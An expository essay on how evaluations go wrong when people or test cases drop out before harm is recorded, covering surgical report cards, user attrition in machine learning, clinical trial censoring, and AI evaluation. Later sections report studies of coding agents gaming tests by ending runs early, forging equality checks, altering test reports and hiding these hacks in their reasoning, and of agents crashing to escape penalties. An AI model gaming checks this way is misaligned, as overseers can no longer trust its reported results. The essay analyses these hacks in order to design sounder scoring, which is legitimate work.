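Whether the report cards appeared to help or harm patients depended on which patients were counted. Among bypass patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Among all heart attack patients, they rose by 0.45 points from a base of 33%, but this increase was only marginally significant. Other outcomes clearly worsened for heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two points, from a base of 9.4%, and more of them had another heart attack.

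Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run. The evidence on deaths is the weakest part of their case. Only two states published results, so anything else that changed there at the same time could look like an effect of the report cards, although the findings on heart failure held up when those states were compared only with their neighbours. Some of the sorting may also have helped patients, since the sickest increasingly went to teaching hospitals.

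### Studies that found no avoidance

In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) had reached a much more favorable conclusion. Between 1987 and 1992, the share of elderly New Yorkers who left the state for bypass surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and elderly heart attack patients became more likely to have the operation. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationally.

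The figures on access are consistent with Dranove and colleagues, who also found more surgery overall, because surgery can increase overall while the sickest patients get none of the increase. But the studies disagree about who was having surgery. Peterson and colleagues found that New York's bypass patients were becoming higher-risk, while Dranove and colleagues found that those in New York and Pennsylvania were becoming healthier. This may be because the studies used different years and measures of illness.

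Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, looked at New York hospitals that the state had publicly flagged for high mortality. The number of high-risk operations at these hospitals did not change significantly, though it should have fallen if they were protecting their scores by refusing sick patients. They treated about five fewer bypass patients a month in the first year, a drop of about a tenth, and the decline was among lower-risk patients. Their risk-adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before the flag.

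This is good evidence that flagged hospitals did not turn away more sick patients than other hospitals did. It cannot rule out that all New York hospitals avoided sick patients, because the study compares them only with each other. Part of the fall in deaths may also be a return to normal after bad luck, since the state is more likely to flag a hospital after an unusually bad spell.

The most convincing evidence that surgeons did not avoid high-risk patients comes from England, where in June 2013 the National Health Service began publishing death rates among each surgeon's patients after planned bowel cancer operations. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) covered all 111,431 patients in a national audit who were diagnosed between 2011 and 2015, including those who never had an operation. The share who had major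 surgery was 63.3% before publication and 63.2% after. Among patients with planned operations, the death rate predicted from their health stayed at 2.7%, while the actual rate fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, faster than the existing trend.

Surgeons could also have kept risky operations out of the figures by classifying them as urgent, but the share of urgent and emergency operations barely changed (15.5% before and 15.6% after). The study had no comparison group of surgeons whose results stayed private. The audit had also published death rates for each hospital trust since 2010, so any avoidance caused by those figures could have begun before the study did.

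New York later tried to keep doctors from avoiding high-risk patients by officially excluding some of them from its reports. From 2006, its reports on angioplasty, in which doctors open a blocked artery from inside, left out heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) covers a study by McCabe and colleagues in which these patients became 28% more likely to receive angioplasty in New York after the change and 9% more likely in comparison states. The study included 45,977 patients, a quarter of them in New York, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

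A second study casts doubt on whether the exclusion caused the increase. *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* compared matched patients in New York and Michigan, which had no public reporting. According to Healio (2016), angioplasty rates in New York rose from 31.1% in 2002–2005 to 40.7% from 2008 onwards. In Michigan they rose from 41.2% to 57.8%, with no policy change to explain it.

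The exclusion also gave doctors a reason to show that a patient qualified for it. The results of a right heart catheterisation can establish that a patient meets New York's definition of shock. Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* describes a rise in the procedure among shock patients after 2006, even as it was becoming less common among heart attack patients in general.

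Reviews of the literature suggest that public reporting mostly improves outcomes, but Kelham, Wragg and Jones caution in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (2019) that the studies differ greatly. If doctors are avoiding the sickest patients, any study that counts only treated patients will tend to make reporting look better than it is.

### When badly served users leave

A learning system can lose people from its data without refusing anyone. Speech recognition software may work badly for people with an uncommon accent, who then stop using it and stop supplying recordings. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model what happens when this repeats:

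1. The developer trains a model to minimise the average error over current users.
2. Each group of users experiences its own level of error, and more people leave a group when its error is higher.
3. New users arrive in each group at a steady rate.
4. The developer retrains the model on whoever is now using it.

Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $R_k$ that group's average error under the current model, $\theta^{(t)}$. The retention function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay at each level of error, and $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals. Then

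$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\!\left(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\right)+b_k.$$

In one of their examples, every user in one group has the value 1, every user in the other has −1, and the model must choose a single number for everyone. A user's error is the squared distance between that number and their value. The number that minimises average error is the average of all users' values, so it is closer to the larger group's value.

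| Minority share | Model's choice | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |

The average error falls as the minority shrinks, even though the remaining minority users are worse off in each row. Hashimoto and colleagues set the retention rate at $e^{-x}$ for an error of $x$. When the minority's share is 10%, about 96% of majority users stay for another round, but only 4% of minority users do. An exactly equal split would last, but even a small imbalance grows. The same number of minority users still arrive each round, but they leave almost at once while majority users accumulate.

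In each round, the training algorithm in this model minimises error over the users it has, and the departures are a side effect. An optimizer that minimised average error over many rounds could learn to serve the minority badly because their departure could lower that average.

The same thing can happen when one model could serve both groups well. In a simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a classifier on two groups that each began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more each round. The classifier was accurate for both at first, but chance differences left one group slightly smaller, and training began to favour the larger group. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from the smaller group remained.

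Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that such a decline can sustain itself. They assume that when one group's share grows, the next model suits that group better, so a larger fraction of its members stay and a smaller fraction of the other group's do. If the groups also start at sizes proportional to their numbers of new arrivals, and both are growing, a group whose share begins to fall will keep losing share. Minimising total error can satisfy the main assumption when people leave because of errors.

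Common fairness rules may not stop a group from shrinking. A company could, for example, approve two groups at equal rates but make more mistakes about one of them. If mistakes drive people away, that group will still shrink. Zhang and colleagues show that a rule can prevent this by equalising whatever makes people leave, but the company has to know what that is.

### Training for the worst-off group

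Hashimoto and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require the developer to know who belongs to which group. Ordinary training minimises average error over $P$, the mix of users in the data. Their method, distributionally robust optimization, minimises

$$R_{\text{dro}}(\theta;r)=\sup_{Q\in B(P,r)}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

Here $\ell(\theta;Z)$ is the model's error on one user's data, $Z$, and $B(P,r)$ contains every reweighting of the data within a distance $r$ of the original mix. The formula gives the highest average error under any of these reweightings, and training minimises it. If no group's share is below $\alpha_{\min}$, setting $r=(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$ allows all the weight to go on any one group, so this worst-case error is at least as high as the worst-off group's error. In practice, the developer can choose a threshold, ignore errors below it and minimise the average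 squared excess above it.

In the two-value example with a 10% minority, this method moves the model's choice from 0.8 back to 0. Everyone's error is then 1, so the average error rises from 0.36 to 1. A developer judged on average error would have to accept a much worse score to keep the minority.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on a program that suggests the next word as people type. They trained 10 versions on mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, half with ordinary training and half with the robust method. A thousand online workers retyped tweets in one dialect or the other, rated the program and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate who would stay over time. With robust training, median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention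 rose from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets. This is weaker evidence than a real deployment, since nobody left and the workers were typing other people's tweets.

The method cannot protect a group that has already disappeared from the data, because reweighting cannot bring it back. The worst-off group's error, used as a measure of harm, also improves if that whole group leaves. The method works in this model because the developer can affect who leaves only through the errors users experience. It would not stop an optimizer that could close users' accounts. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that an attacker's false data can look just like data from a badly served minority, since both produce high errors.

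A model can also be wrong about people who were never in the data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a developer can learn about an app's potential users from its existing users when the app's predictions affect both groups. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the data seem to confirm a model that is wrong about most people.

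*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decisions such as lending, where a bank learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. When a fixed cutoff decides who gets a loan, retraining on the borrowers' outcomes can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one the bank would get if it saw everyone's outcomes. The proposed remedy minimises an upper limit on the error, and this limit can be calculated without the missing outcomes. This method needs some knowledge of how likely different applicants are to repay, and it works better when more outcomes are visible.

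### Declining questions in AI tests

When the population at risk consists of test questions, a model can exclude a question by declining to answer it. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, which a model gets right 95% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which it gets right 30% of the time. The table compares three policies. In the last column, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining earns nothing.

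| Policy | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Right, as a share of all 100 questions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 31% | 69% | −24 |
| Decline the hard questions | 5% | 57% | 48 |
| Decline everything | 0/0 | 0% | 0 |

Counting only attempted questions cuts the error rate from 31% to 5% without making the model any better at answering. The rate would still fall to 3% if wrong answers were divided by all 100 questions, and it would be zero for a model that declined every question.

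Most prominent tests have the opposite flaw. They grade a model on the share of all questions it answers correctly, so "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer and a model scores best by always guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

Declining is often right. A model with no evidence about a patient's allergies should say so, just as a surgeon should refuse an operation that would probably kill the patient. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests allow for this by stating in their instructions how confident a model must be before answering. A test can enforce a confidence target of $t$ by deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering then gains points on average only if the chance of being right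 is above $t$.

The table uses a target of 75%, so declining the hard questions is the best policy. With a target of 20%, the penalty is a quarter of a point, and answering everything scores higher, at about 61 points to 56. The target has to reflect how much harm a wrong answer would do.

A confidence target gives the model little reason to work harder on difficult questions. If extra effort would raise its chance of a right answer from 30% to 80%, then at a 75% target the model would score only 0.2 points more on average than by declining to answer.

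A test also needs questions that the model ought to answer, or it cannot detect too much caution. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports one test of 100 questions that the model should always decline for lack of evidence, so a program that declined everything would get full marks. A second test had 50 items, some of them answerable, and scored both correct answers and correct refusals. The paper's system responded correctly to 96–98% of the items on three older models, and it answered when it should have declined at most 4% of the time. But on two of those models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it declined 10% of the answerable questions, which the hallucination rate alone would not have shown.

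### Fixing the denominator at entry

Clinical trials use intention-to-treat analysis to deal with exclusion after enrolment. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random and then count each patient in the assigned group, whether or not the patient receives the treatment.

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to an operation and 1,000 to ordinary care. In each group, 900 people have a 1% risk of dying within the year and 100 have a 20% risk, the same mix as in the earlier example. The operation has no effect, and surgeons perform it only on the 900 low-risk people. If researchers count only those who had the operation, 9 of 900 die, or 1.0%, against 2.9% with ordinary care, so the operation appears to prevent about two-thirds of deaths. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all 1,000 people assigned to the operation, and the rate is then 2.9% in both groups.

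The drawback is that intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of being assigned a treatment, which is smaller than the effect of receiving it if many of the people assigned to it never do. It also needs an outcome for everyone, which researchers may not have for people who drop out.

The studies by Dranove and colleagues and by Vallance and colleagues similarly counted people with a disease instead of people who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards could do the same. They found no robust sign that hospitals had changed whom they treated in California and Wisconsin, which were already reporting deaths by illness. This is only mildly encouraging, because those report cards used less detailed data and may have had little influence.

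Companies that run online experiments use a related check. They might randomly send half their visitors to a new version of a page, then compare the number of people recorded in each group with the number expected. A difference too large to be chance is a sample ratio mismatch. With 100,000 visitors and an even split, a count of 49,300 on the new page and 50,700 on the old one gives

$$\frac{(49{,}300-50{,}000)^2}{50{,}000}+\frac{(50{,}700-50{,}000)^2}{50{,}000}=19.6.$$

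Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 100,000 experiments. The new page may be so slow that some visitors leave before the company records them, which could make the page look better if those visitors were the least satisfied. The check shows that something is wrong but not who is missing. It can also pass when people are missing, such as when one version loses 700 beginners and the other loses 700 experts.

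Both methods cover only the people who enter the trial or experiment. If surgeons had turned away all 200 high-risk people before the random assignment, each group would contain 900 low-risk people. The group sizes would match, and an intention-to-treat analysis would correctly show that the operation had no effect on the people in the trial. But the reported death rate would be 1.0% in both groups, and the trial's data would not show that 200 people were missing.

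A cancer registry or hospital admission records could identify the excluded patients, but even good records are incomplete. In Vallance and colleagues' study, the group with planned operations came from an audit that covered about 92% of bowel cancer patients admitted to English hospitals. The audit would not include a patient who died undiagnosed.

The problem is harder for a company that only has a list of its own users. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that new users keep arriving at the same rate however badly the system treats their group. But people who leave may warn others, who then never sign up and never appear in the company's data.

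## Ending observation before the harm is seen

People who have entered a study can still be lost from its results through censoring, which happens when observation ends before anyone knows whether they will suffer the harm. According to *An Introduction to Survival Statistics*, the usual reasons are that researchers lose contact with someone, another event intervenes, or the study ends before the outcome has had time to occur.

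Most methods for such data assume that the people who leave resemble those who stay. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes how this assumption can fail in studies of how long patients keep taking a drug. Patients whose treatment isn't working are more likely both to give up the drug and to move to another hospital, where the researchers lose track of them. If many of them move, the remaining patients are mostly those whom the drug suits, so patients seem to stay on it longer than they do.

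### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Suppose a company follows 100 users of a product for six months. The product will harm 15 of them in month three and another 5 in month six, so the true risk is 20%.

The usual way to estimate such a risk when some people leave early is the Kaplan–Meier method. At each time when a harm occurs, it takes the fraction of people still under observation who escape, and it multiplies these fractions together:

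$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of people harmed at time $t_j$, and $n_j$ is the number under observation just before $t_j$. $\hat S(t)$ is the estimated chance of avoiding harm through time $t$, so the estimated risk is $1-\hat S(t)$. If the company follows everyone, $\hat S$ is $\frac{85}{100}\times\frac{80}{85}=0.80$, and the estimated risk is 20%.

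Now suppose that 17 of the 85 users still unharmed after month three move away in month four, for reasons that have nothing to do with the product. On average they include one of the five people whom it would harm in month six. The company then records four harms among the 68 users who remain, and the estimate is

$$1-\frac{85}{100}\times\frac{64}{68}=20\%.$$

Simpler calculations give the wrong answer. Dividing the 19 recorded harms by all 100 users gives 19%, and leaving out the 17 who moved gives 23%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is correct because it counts each user for as long as the company observed them.

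If an optimizer minimizing the estimate could predict whom the product was about to harm, it could stop collecting data on those people instead of on users chosen at random. It could drop the 15 users due to be harmed in month three just before the harm occurred. The company would then record no harms that month and five among the remaining 85 users in month six. The estimate would be $1-\frac{80}{85}$, or about 6%, although the product still harmed 20 people.

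The calculation in effect gives the missing users the same risk as those who remain. It allows for about one harm among the 15 people cut off, but the product harmed all of them.

### Why the records cannot reveal it

The company's records show 15 users leaving in month three, five harms in month six and 80 users unharmed at the end. The records would be the same if 15 ordinary users had moved house and the true risk were about 6%, so no calculation from the records alone can distinguish the two cases.

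The statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 that recorded times alone can never show whether people's departures depend on the harm they are about to suffer. An explanation in which departures and harms are independent always fits the times equally well, no matter how strongly the two are actually related. Following a million users instead of 100 would not help, because both explanations would fit the larger data set too.

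The records still show that the true risk is between 5% (if none of the 15 missing users came to harm) and 20% (if all of them did).

The way a study was run can also give grounds for suspicion. *Harvesting information from Kaplan-Meier plots* suggests comparing the date when the last patient enrolled with the date when the researchers closed the data. If the gap is longer than the wait for a first scan, every patient had time to have one, so the closing date can't explain any censoring before that scan. Unequal dropout between two groups is another warning sign. *Neoadjuvant followed by adjuvant pembrolizumab in melanoma* cites an analysis of cancer trials in which early censoring differed between groups by an average of 2 percentage points. In the melanoma trial it examines, the estimated difference was 5.6 points, with more early censoring in the experimental group. Side effects may have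 led the frailest patients in that group to drop out, and they were perhaps the most likely to relapse.

These checks find clumsy or accidental censoring. An optimizer could pass the second check by also ending observation early for an equal number of low-risk people in the other group, which would also make that group's results look worse.

### Early dropout in a lung cancer trial

CodeBreaK 200 was a trial of sotorasib, a tablet for lung cancers with a particular mutation. It compared sotorasib with docetaxel, an older chemotherapy given by drip, in 345 patients. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. A patient who leaves before a scan shows growth is censored.

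Patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug, and many of them wanted sotorasib. According to a briefing document from the US drug regulator, the FDA (2023), press releases about sotorasib's benefits began almost a year before the first patient enrolled. Of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel, 23 never took a dose, compared with 2 of the 171 assigned to sotorasib. In its slides, the FDA attributed 20 of those 23 cases to patients asking to leave or withdrawing consent. In *Sotorasib in KRASG12C mutated lung cancer*, Olivier, Haslam and Prasad (2022) reconstructed individual results from the published curves and estimated that 33% of the docetaxel group and 16% of the sotorasib group were censored within six months.

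Median progression-free survival was 5.6 months with sotorasib and 4.5 months with docetaxel, with a hazard ratio of 0.66. Olivier and colleagues suggest that censoring may have produced at least part of this difference. Patients who left the docetaxel group may have been healthier, wealthier or better connected, and so better able to get sotorasib or a similar drug elsewhere. The patients who remained would then have been frailer on average, which would make docetaxel look worse than it was. This is plausible, but nobody knows how the missing patients fared. Dropout can also make a drug look better than it is, if side effects cause the frailest patients taking it to leave the trial.

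Amgen, which makes sotorasib, replied that the hazard ratio stayed between 0.60 and 0.72 in several analyses with different assumptions. The FDA was not reassured, partly because the five-week gain was shorter than the six-week interval between scans. In October 2023 its outside advisers voted 10 to 2 that the main result could not be reliably interpreted. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) list early dropout among the reasons, along with scan readings that favoured sotorasib and patients who switched to it before independent reviewers had confirmed that their cancer had grown. The two dissenters pointed out that the trial had met its goal in an intention-to-treat analysis. Such an analysis keeps patients who drop out in their assigned groups, but it cannot replace their missing scans. The FDA later declined to grant full approval, according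 to Targeted Oncology (2024).

The result can be unreliable even if nobody drove these patients out. They had their own reasons to leave, and *Learning from sotorasib* discusses ways to weaken those reasons. Researchers can explain to patients why staying matters, promise them the new drug later, or hide who is getting which drug. These measures work on patients who would otherwise choose to leave, but they don't stop an optimizer from removing patients itself.

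### Correcting for people who leave

Statisticians have three main ways to correct for people leaving. The table applies them to the company's 100 users, with a true risk of 20% in both columns.

| Method | 17 users leave at random | Optimizer cuts off 15 users |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier | 20% | 5.9% |
| Weighting by the chance of staying | 20% | 6.8% |
| Range over all possible assumptions | 19% to 36% | 5% to 20% |
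| Counting every missing user as harmed | 36% | 20% |

The first remedy, inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, is the correction already described for deaths from other causes. It gives more weight to some of the people who stay, and it fails in the same way if the optimizer can predict harm better than the company's records allow.

Suppose all the company knows is which users have complained about the product. The product will harm 16 of the 40 who have and only 4 of the 60 who have not. The 15 users whom the optimizer cuts off are 12 of those who complained and 3 others. Of the users who complained, 28 out of 40 remain, and the product harms 4 of them. Of the others, 57 out of 60 remain, and it harms one. The weighted number of harms is

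$$4\times\frac{40}{28}+1\times\frac{60}{57}=6.8,$$

which gives a risk of 6.8%. The correction recovers less than one percentage point of the 14 that the optimizer hid.

Sensitivity analysis calculates how the result would change under different assumptions about the missing people. If a fraction $q$ of the 15 missing users came to harm, the true risk is $(5+15q)/100$. Suppose a regulator would withdraw the product at a risk of 10%. The risk reaches 10% when $q$ is one third, nearly six times the rate of harm among the users who stayed. The value at which the decision changes is called the tipping point. The FDA did this kind of analysis for the patients who left CodeBreaK 200 early or switched drugs.

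A reviewer then has to judge whether the tipping point is believable. With ordinary dropout, a rate nearly six times as high would seem far-fetched, and the product would stay on sale. But the true value of $q$ is 1, because the optimizer chose people it knew were about to be harmed. Experience of ordinary dropout is a poor guide to what such an optimizer can do, so the only safe range is the full one, here 5% to 20%.

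The third remedy takes the top of that range and counts every missing person as harmed. Keeping someone under observation then adds their risk, $p_i$, to the expected number of harms, while losing track of them adds 1. Since $p_i$ is never more than 1, ending someone's observation can't improve the score.

The 20% in the last row of the table is correct only because everyone the optimizer cut off was harmed. When 17 users leave at random, the same rule gives 36%, which is much too high. The rule would penalize a clinic for every patient who moved house, so the clinic might refuse to enrol students and other people likely to move, which would bring back exclusion.

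Counting missing people as harmed can also backfire when the score compares two groups. In CodeBreaK 200, more patients were missing from the docetaxel group, so treating every missing patient as a failure would make sotorasib look still better. An optimizer scored on how far a new drug beats an old one would raise its score by driving patients out of the old drug's group. A more cautious rule counts missing patients as failures in the new drug's group and as successes in the old drug's group.

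Even with a single group, the rule depends on knowing who is missing. A smoker counts as a failure if the clinic cancels the scan, but as healthy if the clinic uses a machine too poor to show a small tumour. An optimizer could also delay the harm until after the last scheduled scan, as the drug with a molecular clock delayed its poison. The evaluator therefore has to control the length of follow-up and the quality of each check as well as the list of people.

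### Test runs that end early

When a program checks a coding agent's work, the tests are the population at risk, and a failed test is the harm. Suppose the agent's code would fail four of ten tests, but some of the ten never run. The reported failure rate then depends on how the program treats the tests that didn't run.

| What the agent does | Unrun tests count as passed | Unrun tests are left out | Unrun tests count as failed |
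|---|---|---|---|
| Lets all ten run | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Skips the four that would fail | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Ends the run before the first test | 0% | 0/0 | 100% |

Much testing software works roughly as in the first column. It reports success unless it has recorded a failure, so a submission can pass by ending the testing process before its answers are checked and signaling success. This favors the agent more than Kaplan–Meier favors the company, since Kaplan–Meier at least allows for some harm among the people who left.

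Reinforcement learning can teach agents to exploit this. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, showed that training on coding tasks can draw out hacks a model already knows about. It also found misaligned reasoning behind final answers that looked safe. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), used the same three hacks as the Anthropic study. One ends the test run before any failure is recorded. The other two are closer to falsification. One of them returns an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, and the other changes failing results to passes in the test report.

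Researchers trained four open-weight models on difficult programming problems, with rewards based on ordinary testing software. They also checked the solutions with a stricter evaluator that ran each one directly and counted a run that ended without an answer as a failure. In one set of experiments, the instructions described hacks for passing the ordinary tests. The share of solutions passing those tests rose during training, while the share passing the strict evaluator stayed near zero. Almost all the passes came from hacks, mainly ending the run early. Telling the models not to cheat delayed the hacks and made them somewhat less common but did not prevent them.

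In other experiments the instructions did not mention hacks, but the models had trained on invented documents about the testing software. Two of the four, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, came to favour ending the run early. When they cheated, their written reasoning almost always left out the hack or presented it as legitimate, so someone reading only the reasoning would usually have missed it.

Hu and colleagues then gave Gemma's solutions to other models, which had not had this training, as examples for solving new problems. With five examples, confirmed hacks appeared in 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's submissions, 15% of Claude Opus 4.7's, 9% of Claude Opus 5's and 0.2% of GPT-5.5's. Examples of the hack that alters the test report led to much higher rates, over 70% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Hu and colleagues think this is because a file that adjusts test reports looks like a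 normal part of testing, whereas a command to shut everything down has no obvious link to the problem.

That protection can wear off. In a chain where each copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro learned from the one before, comments justifying the early exit became more common and more persuasive. Gemini 3.5 Flash, when shown the sixth copy's solutions and allowed to revise its work, cheated in 91% of the cases where its first attempt failed, compared with 35% when shown Gemma's original solutions. The researchers had deliberately trained the source of these solutions to cheat, so the percentages don't show how often the models would end test runs early in everyday use.

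For agents without such a source, the evidence comes from studies that count skipped tests as part of broader categories. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reviews how one of the team's models behaved on software repair tasks. In 3.7% of runs the model changed the tests, a category that includes weakening them, altering the expected answers and marking tests to be skipped. In 8.3% it changed the surrounding testing setup, including which tests would run.

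The model solved 60% of tasks overall, but only 47% of those where it changed the tests and 41% of those where it changed the setup. The Qwen team had already closed several loopholes, which may be why tampering brought so little reward. The model may also have tampered more on tasks that were hard for it. Some of these changes could be legitimate. For example, one agent planned to skip certain tests on software versions that lacked the feature being tested, which a careful engineer might also do.

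Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, looked for deliberate cheating by a small coding agent they had trained at Microsoft. They found attempts in about 2% to 3% of its runs, most often by weakening a test that would later decide its grade. Before grading, their software replaces the agent's version of those test files with its own, so weakening or skipping a test in them gains the agent nothing. The software does not replace every test file, so a skip marker added elsewhere could still hide a failure. Kim and colleagues also count invalid final results as failures, which removes the reward for breaking the program before the tests can finish. They report that no attempt succeeded, although their appendix labels as effective one attempt in which the agent appears to have fetched the published solution.

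### Agents that end their own episodes

In an older case from 2017, an agent playing a computer game killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2, which meant its designers would never see how badly it played that level. Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming, quoted in Mind Matters' *AI, it turns out, can solve any problem*, includes this case.

Reinforcement learning often divides experience into episodes, and an agent's score is the sum of its rewards until the episode ends. An agent that can end the episode therefore maximizes its score by doing so whenever it expects the remaining rewards to add up to less than zero. If the only rewards are penalties for harm, continuing can never raise the score, so the agent does best by ending the episode immediately.

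Suppose an agent looks after a hospital ward for eight hours and loses a point for every fall recorded during its session. Patients fall about once every two hours. An agent that completes the session can expect a score of −4, while one that crashes its own software at the start scores 0. The patients go on falling, unrecorded. (A robot that kept knocking people over would be different, because switching itself off would actually prevent harm.)

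One fix is to deduct points for each hour the agent leaves unobserved. At 0.3 points an hour, an agent that crashes at the start loses 2.4 points, which is still better than losing 4. At 1 point an hour it loses 8, so it scores higher by staying.

But the system may still choose when to crash. If it detects that two patients are about to fall with 15 minutes left, crashing adds a quarter of a point to its penalty and avoids two points for the falls. To remove this incentive, the penalty for crashing has to be at least as large as the worst harm that could occur in the remaining time. This is the same principle as counting every missing person as harmed. It also means a very large penalty for accidental crashes, which could matter if the hospital's computers are unreliable.

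### Counting responses until an unsafe one

Censoring is easier to handle when the evaluator controls it. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) apply survival analysis to language models. For a given prompt, they count how many responses a model produces until one is unsafe, for example because it contains toxic language. This number, $T$, corresponds to a patient's survival time.

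Unsafe responses can be so rare that a test seldom finds any. If one in a million of a model's responses is unsafe, and responses are independent, a test of ten responses will include an unsafe one only about once in 100,000 tries. The evaluator has to stop at some point. Let $T$ be the number of responses it takes to get an unsafe one. If the evaluator stops after $C$ responses without finding any, the test shows only that $T$ is greater than $C$.

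Davidov and colleagues calculate a lower bound on $T$ for each prompt rather than estimating $T$ exactly. They choose the bounds so that, for a target share of new prompts such as 90%, the model should give at least that many responses before an unsafe one. They get candidate bounds from a prediction model and test them on a separate set of prompts. For each test prompt, the evaluator chooses a limit $C$ at random, with probabilities that may depend on the prompt.

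Suppose the proposed bound is 50 responses for each of 1,000 test prompts, and the evaluator gives a random quarter of them a limit of at least 50. Among these 250 prompts, 20 produce an unsafe response too early. Each stands for four prompts, so the estimated error is

$$\frac{20\times4}{1{,}000}=8\%.$$

This is below the permitted 10%, so the method can try a higher bound. The calculation again uses inverse-probability weighting, but here the evaluator set each prompt's chance of staying under observation, whereas statisticians in a clinical trial have to estimate that chance from the records.

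The evaluator must choose each limit without looking at the responses. If it stopped early whenever the responses began to look worrying, it would be doing what the optimizer did to the company's users, and the guarantee would fail. The method allows responses to the same prompt to depend on each other, so it can also cover an attacker who keeps rewording a request. But the test prompts must be a random sample of the kind the model will receive in use.

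The guarantee also weakens when each observed prompt has to stand for many others. With a largest weight of $\gamma$, $n$ test prompts and a chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, it falls short of the target by up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

For a weight of 4, 1,000 prompts and a 5% chance of failure, the shortfall is 33 percentage points, so a 90% target is guaranteed to reach only 57%. With 100,000 prompts, the shortfall is about 3 points. The method also can't support a bound longer than the highest limit the evaluator uses, because no prompt is observed for that long.

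A model that could crash the test when it was about to give an unsafe response would control when the test stopped, instead of the evaluator. Counting every crash as an unsafe response would restore the guarantee, because a deliberate crash could then not make the bound too high, though an accidental crash would make it too low. This would not help against a model that declined every request, since a refusal counts as a safe response.

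## Counting death and removal as outcomes

If an evaluator counts every crash as an unsafe response, ending the test becomes a bad outcome. Trial statisticians can likewise count death as a harm, so that a patient who dies before suffering the measured harm raises the harm figure instead of lowering it.

### Five strategies for deaths and other interruptions

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree common standards, completed a guideline on this problem in November 2019. The US edition is the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). It uses the term "intercurrent event" for anything after treatment starts that changes what a later measurement means or makes it impossible to take. It lists five strategies for such events. In a twelve-week asthma trial that measures lung function at the end, they would work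 like this:

- Treatment policy: researchers use the week-12 measurement even if the patient has stopped taking the drug, which they cannot do if the patient has died.
- Hypothetical: they estimate what the measurement would have been if the event had not happened.
- Composite variable: they make the event part of the outcome, for example by giving a patient who dies the worst possible lung score.
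- While on treatment, or while alive: they use only measurements from before the event.
- Principal stratum: they compare only patients who would have reached week 12 alive on either treatment.

The guideline calls death perhaps the most salient example of the composite strategy. If a treatment saves lives, averaging only over survivors leaves out its main benefit.

Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024) point out in *The estimands framework*, a primer on the guideline, that a randomised trial with complete data can estimate a composite with minimal assumptions, whereas the hypothetical and principal stratum strategies need assumptions that nobody can check against the data. An optimizer scored on a composite therefore has no statistical model to exploit, and has to change what happens to people or what the records contain.

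But the guideline classes people who withdraw from a study as missing data, not as intercurrent events. A rule that counts deaths as failures doesn't cover patients who disappear, so the evaluator needs a separate rule for them, such as counting them as harmed.

### Days alive without a ventilator

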